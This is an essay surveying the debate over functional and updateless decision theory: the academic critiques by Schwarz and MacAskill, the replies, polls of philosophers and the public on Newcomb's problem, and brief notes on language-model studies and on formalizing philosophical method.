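Solutions that carried over from one problem to another would favour Kosoy's view. If someone defined logical counterfactuals to deal with the five-and-ten problem, and the definition also settled when an agent should stop simulating its predictor, the result would be hard to dismiss as a patch. Proofs that certain demands conflict, of which Macé and colleagues give a small example, would also count, because they show what no theory can do. The programme would look like a failure if each repair helped only with the case that prompted it, or if a theory without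 logical counterfactuals or updatelessness gave equally good advice.

Of the five open problems that cousin_it listed in 2010, Dai said in 2023 that four were definitely still open and that he was unsure about the other. The delay alone is weak evidence that these problems have no solution, because few people were working on them and thirteen years is short compared with how long philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem. It is stronger evidence against the impression UDT gave in 2009 that one simple change had dealt with most of the difficulties at once.

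## Referees and critics in academic philosophy

Most people who worked on these open problems thought UDT was at least partly right. Academic philosophers who examined FDT had more basic objections. Philosophy journals reviewed two papers defending the theory and published only one.

### The paper that passed

Soares wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus* with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist. They presented an early version at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle (Soares and Levinstein 2017). MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and noted that the journal had once come second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals. The paper appeared in May 2020.

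Levinstein and Soares (2020) offer a case in which CDT rules out the option that turns out best. As in Death in Damascus, Death predicts where the agent will be tomorrow and goes there. The agent can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, both for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. The payoffs in dollars are:

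| The agent goes to | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed while it compares its options. Olympus is then worse than either city in every column, so the agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death and gets nothing. An FDT agent expects Death's location to vary with its own decision, so it compares payoffs of 0, 0 and 500 and chooses Olympus. Causal decision theorists disagree about what their theory implies in the original Damascus problem, where each city looks better once the agent leans towards the other. But they must reject Olympus here, because every standard version of CDT forbids an option that does worse whatever Death has done.

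The case puts a two-boxer in a slightly worse position than Newcomb's problem does. Someone who took both boxes can say that she took all the money there was, but someone who goes to Aleppo and finds Death there has to admit that she would have lived in Damascus. She therefore regrets her choice of city, which is awkward for CDT. She doesn't regret staying off Olympus, though, because with Death in Aleppo, climbing it would have been worse still, costing her $1.

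An EDT agent climbs too, because climbing is good evidence that Death will be on Olympus. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2017), therefore overstated the result by claiming that FDT outperforms all earlier theories in every case the paper considers. Levinstein and Soares need a different example, the XOR blackmail, to distinguish FDT from EDT.

The journal draft is more careful than the announcement. It concedes that FDT requires a theory of logical counterfactuals and a theory of similarity between algorithms, that nobody has either, and that Newcomb's problem can't decide the matter because intuitions about it are so divided. The 2017 abstract called the counterexamples to EDT and CDT "fatal", but the published abstract drops the word. The draft's main examples also omit FDT's most disputed recommendations, such as leaving $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent. Acceptance meant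 that the referees thought the argument worth publishing, not necessarily that they believed it.

### The paper that did not

Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of revision. In 2018 Schwarz took the unusual step of publishing his complaints, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, to explain why he thought the theory was wrong and, separately, why it was struggling in academic philosophy.

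His explanation of the hard time has little to do with whether the theory is true. He thinks a paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place that point correctly in the existing literature, and support it with coherent arguments. He thought this paper met only the first of these standards.

A central part of the proposal was unclear, namely what an agent should suppose when it considers an act. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the large one is empty. In some passages Yudkowsky and Soares write as if the agent should take only the large box because, if it did, it would find a million dollars there. Schwarz objects that, by the normal rules of English, it would find an empty box. In other passages the agent instead supposes that FDT, as a procedure, recommends taking one box. On the first reading, FDT is a version of CDT with odd views about conditionals, since many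 formulations of CDT already tell an agent to ask what would happen if it performed each act. But Yudkowsky and Soares could not consistently have meant this, because under FDT the value of refusing a blackmailer comes from cases where no threat arrives and the agent has nothing to refuse.

The paper did not mention Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", although examples similar to its own had motivated both. It faulted EDT over medical cases like the smoking lesion without addressing Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's argument that such cases would have to be very unusual. It also treated CDT and EDT as resting on intuitions about examples, although their defenders also rely on representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they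 could adapt James Joyce's theorem for CDT to FDT, but Schwarz doubted it. Joyce assumes that an agent becomes certain of an act when it supposes that it performs it. An agent that supposes FDT returns "refuse" mostly expects that no blackmailer will approach it, so it does not become certain that it refuses.

Schwarz thought the paper could have been published after a few more rounds of revision. He denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders, and pointed out that leading journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. "Cheating Death in Damascus" is some evidence for his view. It defended the same theory, cited Gauthier, Spohn and Meacham, made more modest claims, and was accepted. But it also defended less alarming recommendations, so we can't tell how much the presentation mattered. Dai later regretted that MIRI had framed the theory as an advance, a problem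 that better citations would not have fixed.

### Blackmail and a reluctant father

Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong, first because of the actions it recommends. In his simplest example, a victim can keep a ruinous secret quiet by paying a blackmailer $1.

1. The threat has already arrived, and nothing the victim does now can prevent it.
2. She is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not protect her later.
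3. A rational agent picks the best of the outcomes it can still bring about.
4. So she should pay.
5. An FDT agent refuses, because refusers are rarely blackmailed.

Defenders of FDT reject the third premise. They compare policies, as in the mechanical blackmail problem, so the verdict depends on how often the blackmailer errs. If ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay only if the blackmailer is wrong about fewer than one refuser in a million. No real blackmailer is nearly that accurate, though Schwarz stipulates that his blackmailer is extremely reliable.

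A LessWrong commenter called dxu gave a different reply, which a reader passed on to Schwarz. dxu argued that, for all the victim knows, she may not be a real person receiving a real threat but the hypothetical victim whose reaction the blackmailer is working out before deciding whether to write. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. As in counterfactual mugging, dxu's argument requires a predictor who simulates the victim in detail.

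Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents will often do better than selfish CDT agents on average. He thinks a better test is how each theory does across many decision problems, however the agents came to be in them. The payer does better by that test, since she loses $1 and the refuser is ruined. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

Schwarz also points out that an agent can get the benefits of refusing without FDT. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail, and blackmailers will learn to leave her alone. Similarly, a CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Evolution may well have dealt with the problem this way in people. Such values don't help an agent that wants only money, and Schwarz says his ideal agent for a world like ours would still take both boxes.

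His second example concerns a man who is deciding whether to have children.

1. Children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist.
2. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.
3. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none.
4. So, under FDT, he should have children.
5. A CDT agent in his position has none and lives happily.

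Suppose a life without children is worth 10 to him, a life with them 2, and never existing 0. He is 90% sure that his father followed FDT, and assumes that a father who didn't would have had him anyway. Under FDT, having children is worth 2 and having none is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Under CDT, his existence is settled, so having children is worth 2 and having none is worth 10.

A commenter, artifax, replied that the story is impossible if everyone in it is perfectly predictable. The father had children only because he thought the same about the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason and so had no children, which means nobody in the family would exist. Artifax argued that in a less strict version, following FDT makes one more likely to exist, which should count in FDT's favour. Schwarz said that he had meant the less strict version and could see no statistical sense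 in which FDT agents do better in it.

A blackmail victim's own disposition protects her, but the son exists because of his father's. A CDT agent with an FDT father would get the same benefit with no downside, much like the few CDT agents in Dai's mixed population.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the best-known criticism of FDT, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), at the suggestion of Carl Shulman, who wanted to understand why LessWrong and academic decision theorists disagreed. MacAskill imagines the last person in the universe, who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation showed her taking the right one. The predictor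 makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note saying that the prediction was "right".

1. An agent that knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one with the highest payoff. MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.
2. The woman knows that the left box means death and the right box means losing $100.
3. So she should take the right box.
4. An FDT agent takes the left one.
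5. So FDT is wrong.

Demski replies that one should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone has seen the boxes. Suppose the woman values not burning to death at D dollars. If her policy is to take the left box even when she sees a bomb, she loses D dollars with probability one in a trillion trillion. If her policy is to take the right box, she almost certainly loses $100. The first policy is better unless D is more than 100 trillion trillion, and people accept far greater risks of death to save much less than $100. Demski compares her to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds and now complains that the bet was irrational.

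The comparison leaves out a difference that MacAskill's argument depends on. The gambler can't take back his bet, whereas the woman can still take the right-hand box. Demski can answer that a bet you can withdraw after losing is a different bet, and that the predictor would have foreseen the withdrawal. The predictor would indeed have foreseen it for nearly all the women who would withdraw, but this woman already has the bomb in front of her. Neither side gives the other a reason it must accept.

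Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated woman sees. If she sees an empty left box, she takes it. What the real woman would do on seeing a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, so even a UDT agent takes the right box. If the simulated woman sees a bomb, the real one can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish woman should still take the right box, because this saves her life if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is simulated. A UDT agent can't reach this conclusion, because its utility function can't refer to "me". The commenter concluded that this version of the argument counts against UDT as a theory for humans, who may well be selfish in this way, but matters less for an AI, which nobody needs to make selfish.

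### Predictions and mere correlations

MacAskill's next objection is that FDT often fails to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem itself.

1. A predictor can do better than chance without computing anything that the agent computes. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English both, and she only asks where people come from.
2. An FDT agent treats such a link as a mere correlation and takes both boxes.
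3. The intuition in favour of one box never depended on how the predictor works.
4. So FDT fails to respect the intuition that was supposed to motivate it.

Levinstein and Soares accept the second step. In their example, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both, because its eyes would be blue whatever it decided. Demski likewise thinks that a defender of FDT can reject the third step and take one box only when the prediction depends on the decision. But Levinstein and Soares also hold that Death's appointment book depends on the agent's decision just because the book is reliable, whatever method produced it. Eye colour is a reliable predictor too, so the difference has to be that the book would have listed another city if the agent had decided otherwise. FDT has no theory of claims of that kind.

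MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between a physical process that happens to correlate with people's choices and a predictor who studies them. If the process gradually becomes more like a predictor, some tiny physical change must switch the FDT agent from taking two boxes to taking one, which he finds very implausible.

Demski answers that every theory has such switches. An agent might give probability w to the million depending on its decision, and otherwise regard the contents as fixed. Taking one box then gains it w × $1,000,000 in expectation and loses it $1,000. The net gain changes smoothly as w rises, and only the recommended act jumps, at w = 0.1%. A CDT agent that is unsure what causes what also switches at some exact probability. This answers the complaint about jumps, so long as an FDT agent can be uncertain about dependence or dependence comes in degrees, but it leaves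 open what w should be.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay from June 2026, sharpens the objection by comparing two predictors. One checks for a gene that correlates almost perfectly with taking both boxes. The other runs a simulation of the agent that is 99.9% accurate and goes wrong in exactly the cases where the gene does. The two always make the same predictions, so it shouldn't matter which one filled the box. Yet, according to the essay, an FDT agent takes both boxes with the first and one box with the second. Two commenters replied that an FDT agent would take both boxes in both cases. One of them argued that a simulation which always agrees with the gene can't be responding to what FDT recommends. Their reading removes the inconsistency, but it is a little worrying that informed people disagree about what the theory implies in such a simple case.

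### Which algorithm is it running?

MacAskill's hardest objection to answer concerns the idea of running an algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't.

1. If the minus sign means "negative" abroad, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same one.
2. Nothing in the machines themselves settles what the sign means.
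3. So there is no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm, apart from somebody's interpretation.
4. An FDT agent's choice depends on whether the predictor runs the same algorithm as the agent.
5. So there is no fact about what an FDT agent should do.

The calculators may not be much of a problem for functional decision theory. Someone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays, however she reads the minus sign, and logical dependence requires only that the computations be related. One respondent to the 2026 essay made a similar point about two copies of a program, written in languages that differ only in that capital and small letters are swapped. Each copy can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so it can reason about the other copy.

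MacAskill's more troubling example is that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure. On most accounts of computation, a complicated physical system runs very many algorithms at once, because there are so many ways to map its states onto the steps of a program. If part of the economy did match, an agent that supposed its procedure had a different output would also have to suppose a different economy. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of which algorithms a system runs must not have this consequence, and calls the lack of one a big challenge for FDT. He thinks other people need the same account, for example to say whether a computer simulation of a suffering animal suffers. Counting only simple mappings, as Dai did in 1998 when he discounted the minds that one could find in a vat of water, would exclude the economy, but someone would still have to say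 how simple a mapping must be to count.

Schwarz had a related worry about supposing that the procedure recommends something it doesn't. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If an FDT agent reasons this way, it can conclude that the large box would have been both empty and full if the procedure had recommended two boxes. Demski replies that researchers can now assign probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything those statements imply. He admits that this hasn't yet produced the counterfactuals FDT needs.

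### Judging acts and judging rules

Most of these exchanges stem from a disagreement about what it means for a theory to do well. Yudkowsky and Soares put great weight on the utility their agents achieve. MacAskill found that they describe this utility using several different measures, including an agent's results over its life, its average if it met the same dilemma repeatedly, and what it would get in worlds other than its own.

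An example from the Damascus draft shows how much a decision theory's performance depends on how it is measured. In Joyce's "murder lesion" problem, an agent can shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Two thirds of shooters therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17. Levinstein and Soares describe one way of filling in the details under which an FDT agent shoots anyway. The agent keeps the lesion's probability at the original 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 whenever the agent's reasoning controls what it does. They attribute the shooters' poor results to factors outside the decision procedure's control.

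That is reasonable, but a two-boxer says the same about the empty box. Both sides discount some of the losses that go with following their advice, and they disagree about which ones.

Demski defines the best policy precisely, as the one with the highest expected utility under the probabilities that hold at the start of the problem. MacAskill objected that, by this standard, someone who first thought she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since learned that she prefers hummus should still order avocado. Demski replied that the standard applies to policies. If she was initially 60% sure that she preferred avocado, and the sandwich she prefers has utility 1 and the other 0, then always ordering avocado has an expected utility of 0.6, while ordering whichever she turns out to prefer has an expected utility of 1. This resolves the sandwich objection, but it will not persuade someone who thinks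 that the earlier probabilities no longer matter once the bomb is in view.

MacAskill's own diagnosis uses a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness says what makes an act right, and a decision procedure is a method for choosing. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows good rules about openings and the value of pieces. He takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for acts and FDT to be mostly a proposal about procedures, so he thinks it is a mistake to compare them as rivals. He also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. Which procedure is best depends on the world, and nobody should want their daughter to follow FDT in a world where people burn its followers at the stake. A human brain also can't carry out the calculations that any of these theories require.

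He suggests applying CDT to everything separately. Defecting against one's twin is then the right act, but if others can tell what sort of person one is, the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Demski accepts the distinction between the levels but doesn't think that it ends the argument. He says that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best acts. A theory that recommends becoming someone who acts wrongly by its own standards gives conflicting recommendations in a way that FDT does not. A defender of CDT will not see this as a defect. She may think that it is sometimes useful to be irrational, as Schwarz does, and that a theory of rationality ought to imply this.

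Philosophers and AI researchers may seem to disagree more than they do, because philosophers want to know which acts are rational and AI researchers want to know what to build. An engineer can build an agent that refuses blackmail without deciding whether refusing is rational once the threat has come, and Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which rule the engineer should choose. But Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as the normative principle for action, and they compare it with CDT and EDT as an answer to the same question. They think it is irrational to pay the blackmailer, while Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to. The two sides therefore disagree about a human choice, and as Schwarz says, neither can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

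### The argument in 2026

The June 2026 essay argues that decision theorists study which choices are rational, and that people who only want to know how to program an AI should stop offering FDT as superior to the philosophers' theories. In its example, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes only those who she predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. Someone who has been awake for thirty years can't make it any likelier that they woke up, so the author thinks it would be crazy for them to cut off a leg.

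Readers on LessWrong mostly gave the established answers. One said that the argument about benefits "at the time" assumes the causal view, and would equally support taking both boxes. Another thought the complaint about underspecified counterfactuals also applied to CDT, because causal diagrams rely on an idea of intervention that is hard to define without circularity. A third preferred EDT to either theory, and thought it wishful to suppose that a true theory of rationality could never put an agent at odds with its earlier self.

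In July another writer suggested a way to resolve the dispute, which was that the LessWrong group might have been studying commitments all along, rather than decision theory. Everyone agrees that it would be good to commit, before any threat arrives, to refusing a blackmailer. One could go further and commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who has made this commitment refuses to pay the blackmailer, pays the driver who rescued her from the desert, and takes the box with the bomb. She can agree with Schwarz that these acts are irrational when the time comes and still do them out of loyalty to her earlier self, much as people get up early because they decided to the night before. The writer admits that whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb is a question for psychologists.

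This makes the behaviour easier to understand and brings the theory close to McClennen's resolute choice. But it gives up Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that refusing is rational whether or not one has committed to anything. The two views differ about a person who never made the commitment. One of MacAskill's commenters had already described such a person, who sees the bomb, notes that she has bound herself to nothing, and takes the right-hand box. The views also differ when the prediction came before the commitment. If a predictor filled the boxes before a woman was born, nothing she resolves at thirty can have caused what is in them, but an FDT agent still takes one box. The writer thinks this doesn't matter in practice, because nobody has predicted people accurately enough before they committed themselves. But the proposal still needs an account of non-causal dependence to handle Newcomb's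 problem in its original form, and the writer leaves that question open.

### Does any academic decision theorist accept FDT?

The 2026 essay claims that none accepts FDT. Its author first counted one, Levinstein, but then corrected the text to say that Levinstein doesn't accept it either, making the number "literally zero". If the correction is accurate, one of the two people who defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy* does not hold it. This isn't very strange, since philosophers often publish arguments that interest them but don't convince them, and people change their minds.

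The claim is consistent with other evidence. In 2019 MacAskill wrote that the academic decision theory community did not take FDT seriously, and both he and Schwarz reject it. But the claim is one writer's impression, qualified with "I think", and he describes himself as perhaps too junior to count as a philosopher. He cites no poll. One reader objected that many leading philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies and research organizations, and that a good number of them accept some form of FDT, but named none. Whether the claim is right also depends on how much of the theory someone has to accept to count as a supporter. Spohn defends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and Meacham devised a rule under which an agent pays Omega, but neither adopted the link between computations that distinguishes FDT.

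The essay then argues that people should be sceptical of a view that almost all the relevant experts reject after considering it at length. The published record is better evidence that experts reject FDT than that they have considered it at length. When MacAskill wrote his critique, he could point to only one earlier public discussion of FDT by an academic decision theorist, Schwarz's report. A few careful and hostile readings are evidence against a theory, especially when its defenders concede some of the criticisms, but they are weaker evidence than the considered verdict of a whole profession. Most members of the profession have probably never had occasion to reach a verdict on FDT.

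## Surveys of opinion on Newcomb's problem

No one seems to have polled philosophers about FDT or UDT, but researchers have repeatedly polled both philosophers and the public about Newcomb's problem. The results allow a rough test of convergence. Polls can measure agreement fairly well, but convergence also requires shared reasons, which polls usually reveal little about.

### Professional philosophers

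PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, has hosted two surveys of the profession. In November 2009, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) collected answers to thirty questions from 931 philosophers at 99 departments in Europe, North America and Australasia. In late 2020 they repeated those questions, added seventy more and invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

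To compare the two years, PhilPapers uses departments it selected in a similar way each time, mainly by ranking. In 2020 these departments had 2,407 philosophers, of whom 648 (27%) took part. PhilPapers also tracks the people who answered both times.

| Group | One box | Two boxes | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected departments, 2009 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Comparable departments, 2020 | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |
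| People who answered both times, in 2009 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.9% |
| The same people in 2020 | 21.7% | 33.5% | 44.8% |

Dai posted UDT three months before the first survey, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's defence of FDT five months before the second. Between the surveys, the share of philosophers who favoured one box fell by about a percentage point. The figures show no sign that the new theories changed philosophers' views, though five months is too short for a journal article to have had much effect. They also show only the net change, so they would not reveal people switching to one box if as many switched away.

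Respondents in the wider 2020 sample were asked only "one box or two boxes?", which didn't explain the problem to anyone who didn't already know it, and 714 of the 1,785 skipped the question or said that they weren't familiar enough with it. Among the other 1,071, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 31.2% for one box, 39.0% for two and about 30% for other answers. The one-box share is ten points higher than in 2009, but the two figures aren't comparable because the 2009 figure counts people who gave no answer. Counted the same way, the 2020 shares are 18.7% for one box and 23.4% for two. Neither answer has a majority by either count.

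Specialists agree with one another much more. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, 73% of the 48 respondents who specialize in decision theory chose two boxes and 21% chose one. The margin of error for so small a group is about 13 points even if it were a random sample, but a clear majority of specialists evidently favour two-boxing, the wrong choice according to FDT.

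Perhaps specialists understand the arguments better. The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* takes this possibility seriously, and its author, a one-boxer, sees expert opinion as a reason to reconsider. In the 2009 data, 40 philosophy undergraduates favoured one box and 35 favoured two, while faculty leaned towards two. This might mean people move towards two boxes as they learn more, but more than half of the 217 undergraduates said they weren't familiar enough with the problem, and a gap of five people could easily be due to chance.

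Alternatively, people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to become decision theorists. Philosophers of religion show how strong such an effect might be. In the 2020 survey, 78% of those who took a side on God's existence accepted theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Believers are more likely to choose the subject, so few people would conclude that studying religion had taught these philosophers that God exists. The survey recorded people's specialisms and opinions but not which came first, so it can't show how far either explanation applies to decision theorists.

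### LessWrong readers and the general public

In LessWrong's 2012 survey of its readers, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two. The rest were unsure or gave no answer. LessWrong's readers and academic decision theorists, two groups with an unusual interest in the problem, have each come fairly close to agreement, but on opposite answers. If the question has a single right answer, most people in at least one of these groups are wrong. Many LessWrong readers probably first learned about the problem from people who take one box, and some who disagreed may have left the site.

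*A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* summarizes polls collected by the researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. Philosophers usually favour taking two boxes, while other groups tend to favour taking one. The polls with the most respondents came closest to an even split.

People outside philosophy were long thought to be natural one-boxers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier evidence. Of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who sent in a choice in 1974, 483 (74%) preferred one box, but they had just read an argument for each side, and only people who cared enough wrote in. In a controlled 1979 study, 17 of 19 participants took one box, though some may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to rule this out in 1992 by describing a computer program that predicted choices from an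 existing database. Of their 40 participants, 26 (65%) still took one box. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence the past without believing that they can.

The paper then reports two new experiments. Participants imagined being on a game show whose host offers them $1,000, which they may take or refuse. A machine that has made two million predictions without a known error has already predicted their answer. If it predicted they would refuse, they received a million dollars in their bank account before the show. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to taking one box. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people (85%) refused the $1,000. In the second, only 31 of 92 (34%) did.

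The researchers had made three changes. They recruited people through a different website, added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about contestants before they arrive, and asked four comprehension questions about the payoffs instead of two. The original two covered only correct predictions, while the longer list also asked what happens when the machine is wrong. The researchers think the extra questions mattered most, because Shafir and Tversky had given a similar explanation of the prediction and most of their participants still took one box. They suggest that people treat a very strong correlation as if it were causal until something reminds them that the money is either already there or not.

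That is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because all three changes happened at once. The researchers also excluded about 71% of participants in each experiment for failing checks, some of which concerned an unrelated task, so the results describe unusually careful readers. The printed list of four questions repeats one and omits the case where the machine correctly predicts that someone will take the $1,000. This is probably a slip, but if participants saw that list, nothing in it reminded them that people who take the $1,000 usually get nothing more.

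Whatever the cause, one-boxing fell by 51 percentage points after fairly small changes. This undermines any argument that a theory must be right because it agrees with most people about Newcomb's problem.

### What a preference for one box leaves open

Even a stable majority for one box would not show that people accept UDT or FDT, because EDT gives the same answer in the original problem and Spohn reaches it from a version of CDT. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue for one box because a rational person's intentions and decisions must fit together over time. They compare this to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective. Preston Greene proposes judging decision theories by how well they bring about what is ultimately valuable. Applied to dispositions, this test recommends taking one box even if both boxes are transparent, as FDT does.

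An ordinary CDT agent may also take one box if it isn't sure how the boxes work. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argues that anyone facing the problem should give at least a small probability to the hypothesis that the choice affects the contents. Let c be that probability, and suppose that, if the hypothesis is true, the boxes always match the choice. Taking one box then gains the agent $999,000 with probability c and loses it $1,000 otherwise:

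999,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000c − 1,000

The result is positive if c is above 0.1%. Many one-boxers in a poll could therefore be reasoning causally about a slightly different problem from the one the pollster intended.

Counterfactual mugging would be a better test of updateless choice, because both CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay after seeing the coin. No large survey seems to have included it. The closest question in the 2020 survey was about Sleeping Beauty, one of the anthropic puzzles that led Dai to UDT. Of about 430 respondents, 28% gave heads a probability of one third, 19% gave it one half, and 53% gave another answer. The last group would include anyone who thinks, as Dai did in 2001, that Beauty can choose well without such a probability, but also anyone who was undecided.

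Citations are not much better evidence, because a citation count doesn't distinguish between papers that mention FDT, apply it or reject it. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites both "Functional Decision Theory" and "Cheating Death in Damascus", but only in a footnote listing grounds for one-boxing other than EDT, along with work by Gauthier, McClennen, Meacham and Spohn. Its experiments don't use FDT. The 2026 paper on the open-strategy dictator game applies FDT to a problem of its own, while MacAskill and Schwarz discuss the theory in order to reject it.

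### Language models

Researchers now put similar questions to language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures the similarity of two models partly by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. Some of the questions test attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Others test capability, such as whether someone about to face transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. Competent models should agree on the capability questions whichever theory their other answers support, so a high overall match rate need not mean that they agree about Newcomb's problem. Models will also give either answer on request. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes instructions to answer as someone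 who trusts the predictor and takes one box, or as a sceptic who takes both. The sceptic does not represent causal decision theorists, who can trust the predictor completely and still take both boxes. If more capable models agreed more with each other, the cause could be better reasoning or overlapping training text, which probably includes both the philosophers' articles and LessWrong's replies.

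### Agreement and reasons

PhilPapers also asked philosophers about many other questions, and their answers give some indirect evidence about their reasons for one-boxing or two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists 17 groups of respondents in which one-boxers were at least as common as two-boxers. They include communitarians in political philosophy (84 to 67), virtue ethicists (112 to 100) and philosophers who identify with W. V. Quine (33 to 22). These views have no obvious bearing on Newcomb's problem. Perhaps such philosophers have had less contact with decision theory, where two-boxing dominates. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the survey allows many comparisons and several of the groups are small.

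Readers who discussed the collection of polls on LessWrong gave reasons for their choices, and people who made the same choice often disagreed about why. One two-boxer gave the standard dominance argument and complained that one-boxers assume a perfect predictor, which Nozick never described. Another reader thought you should take one box unless you think you can fool the predictor. Someone pointed out in reply that academic decision theorists know they can't fool it and mostly take both boxes anyway. A third reader's answer changed with the wording. In some versions he would count as a one-boxer in a poll, but he would take the one box hoping to find it empty, because he would then be famous as the predictor's first mistake.

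Only the experiments on non-philosophers directly tested a reason that philosophers give. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, distinguishes what an agent should choose from what it would be glad to learn it had chosen. A two-boxer can take the $1,000 and still wish to learn that she had refused it, because that would almost certainly mean she had a million dollars in the bank. To test this, the researchers asked participants to imagine waking up the next morning with no memory of what they had done on the show, and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. Of the 61 people in the second experiment who took the $1,000, 56 preferred to learn that they had taken it. They may just have wanted to hear that they had made the choice they considered right.

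The researchers also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general, since part of their argument is that the contents of the box are already settled. They asked whether people preferred pleasant experiences to be in their future or unpleasant ones to be in their past. In the second experiment, 38% of two-boxers and 42% of one-boxers did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments found no sign that these two-boxers had generally reached the causal decision theorists' verdict by drawing Joyce's distinction or by caring less about the past.

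## What the case suggests about formalizing philosophical method

A few months after he repaired UDT1, Dai began to ask how people manage to do philosophy at all. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai (2010) wrote that creating an AI with goals that are good for humanity seems to require either solving most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or understanding philosophy well enough to program an AI to do it. He wasn't optimistic, but the second option looked slightly easier to him, or at least fewer people had tried it.

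He thought human philosophy was "more effective than it has any right to be", and his main example was the study of probability and choice. People once had no concept of probability. Over time they worked out expected value, subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, which gives some initial probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to those with shorter programs. Then a few people, including Dai, concluded that even an agent with all these tools would sometimes choose badly. His argument can be put in three steps:

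1. People found out that maximizing expected utility with Bayesian updating gives wrong advice in some cases.
2. An agent built strictly on those rules could not find this out.
3. So those rules do not capture the ability that people used.

### Testing the argument

A causal decision theorist denies the first premise. Once the coin has landed heads, paying Omega brings the agent nothing, so she thinks an agent that updates and refuses has chosen correctly. Most specialists would probably sympathize, since most of them favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By 2023, Dai himself was unsure that UDT was on the right track.

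A weaker version of the argument still works if we replace "found out" with "came to doubt". A strict CDT agent would keep buying boxes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, expecting a profit every time. It would learn nothing from its losses, because it knew the seller's record from the start. But a causal decision theorist who looks at the same figures can decide that the theory needs repair. So people can question a rule they have been using, whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem. However, the weaker argument does not imply that such questioning leads to the truth, and an AI that doubted its rules and adopted worse ones would be no use to Dai.

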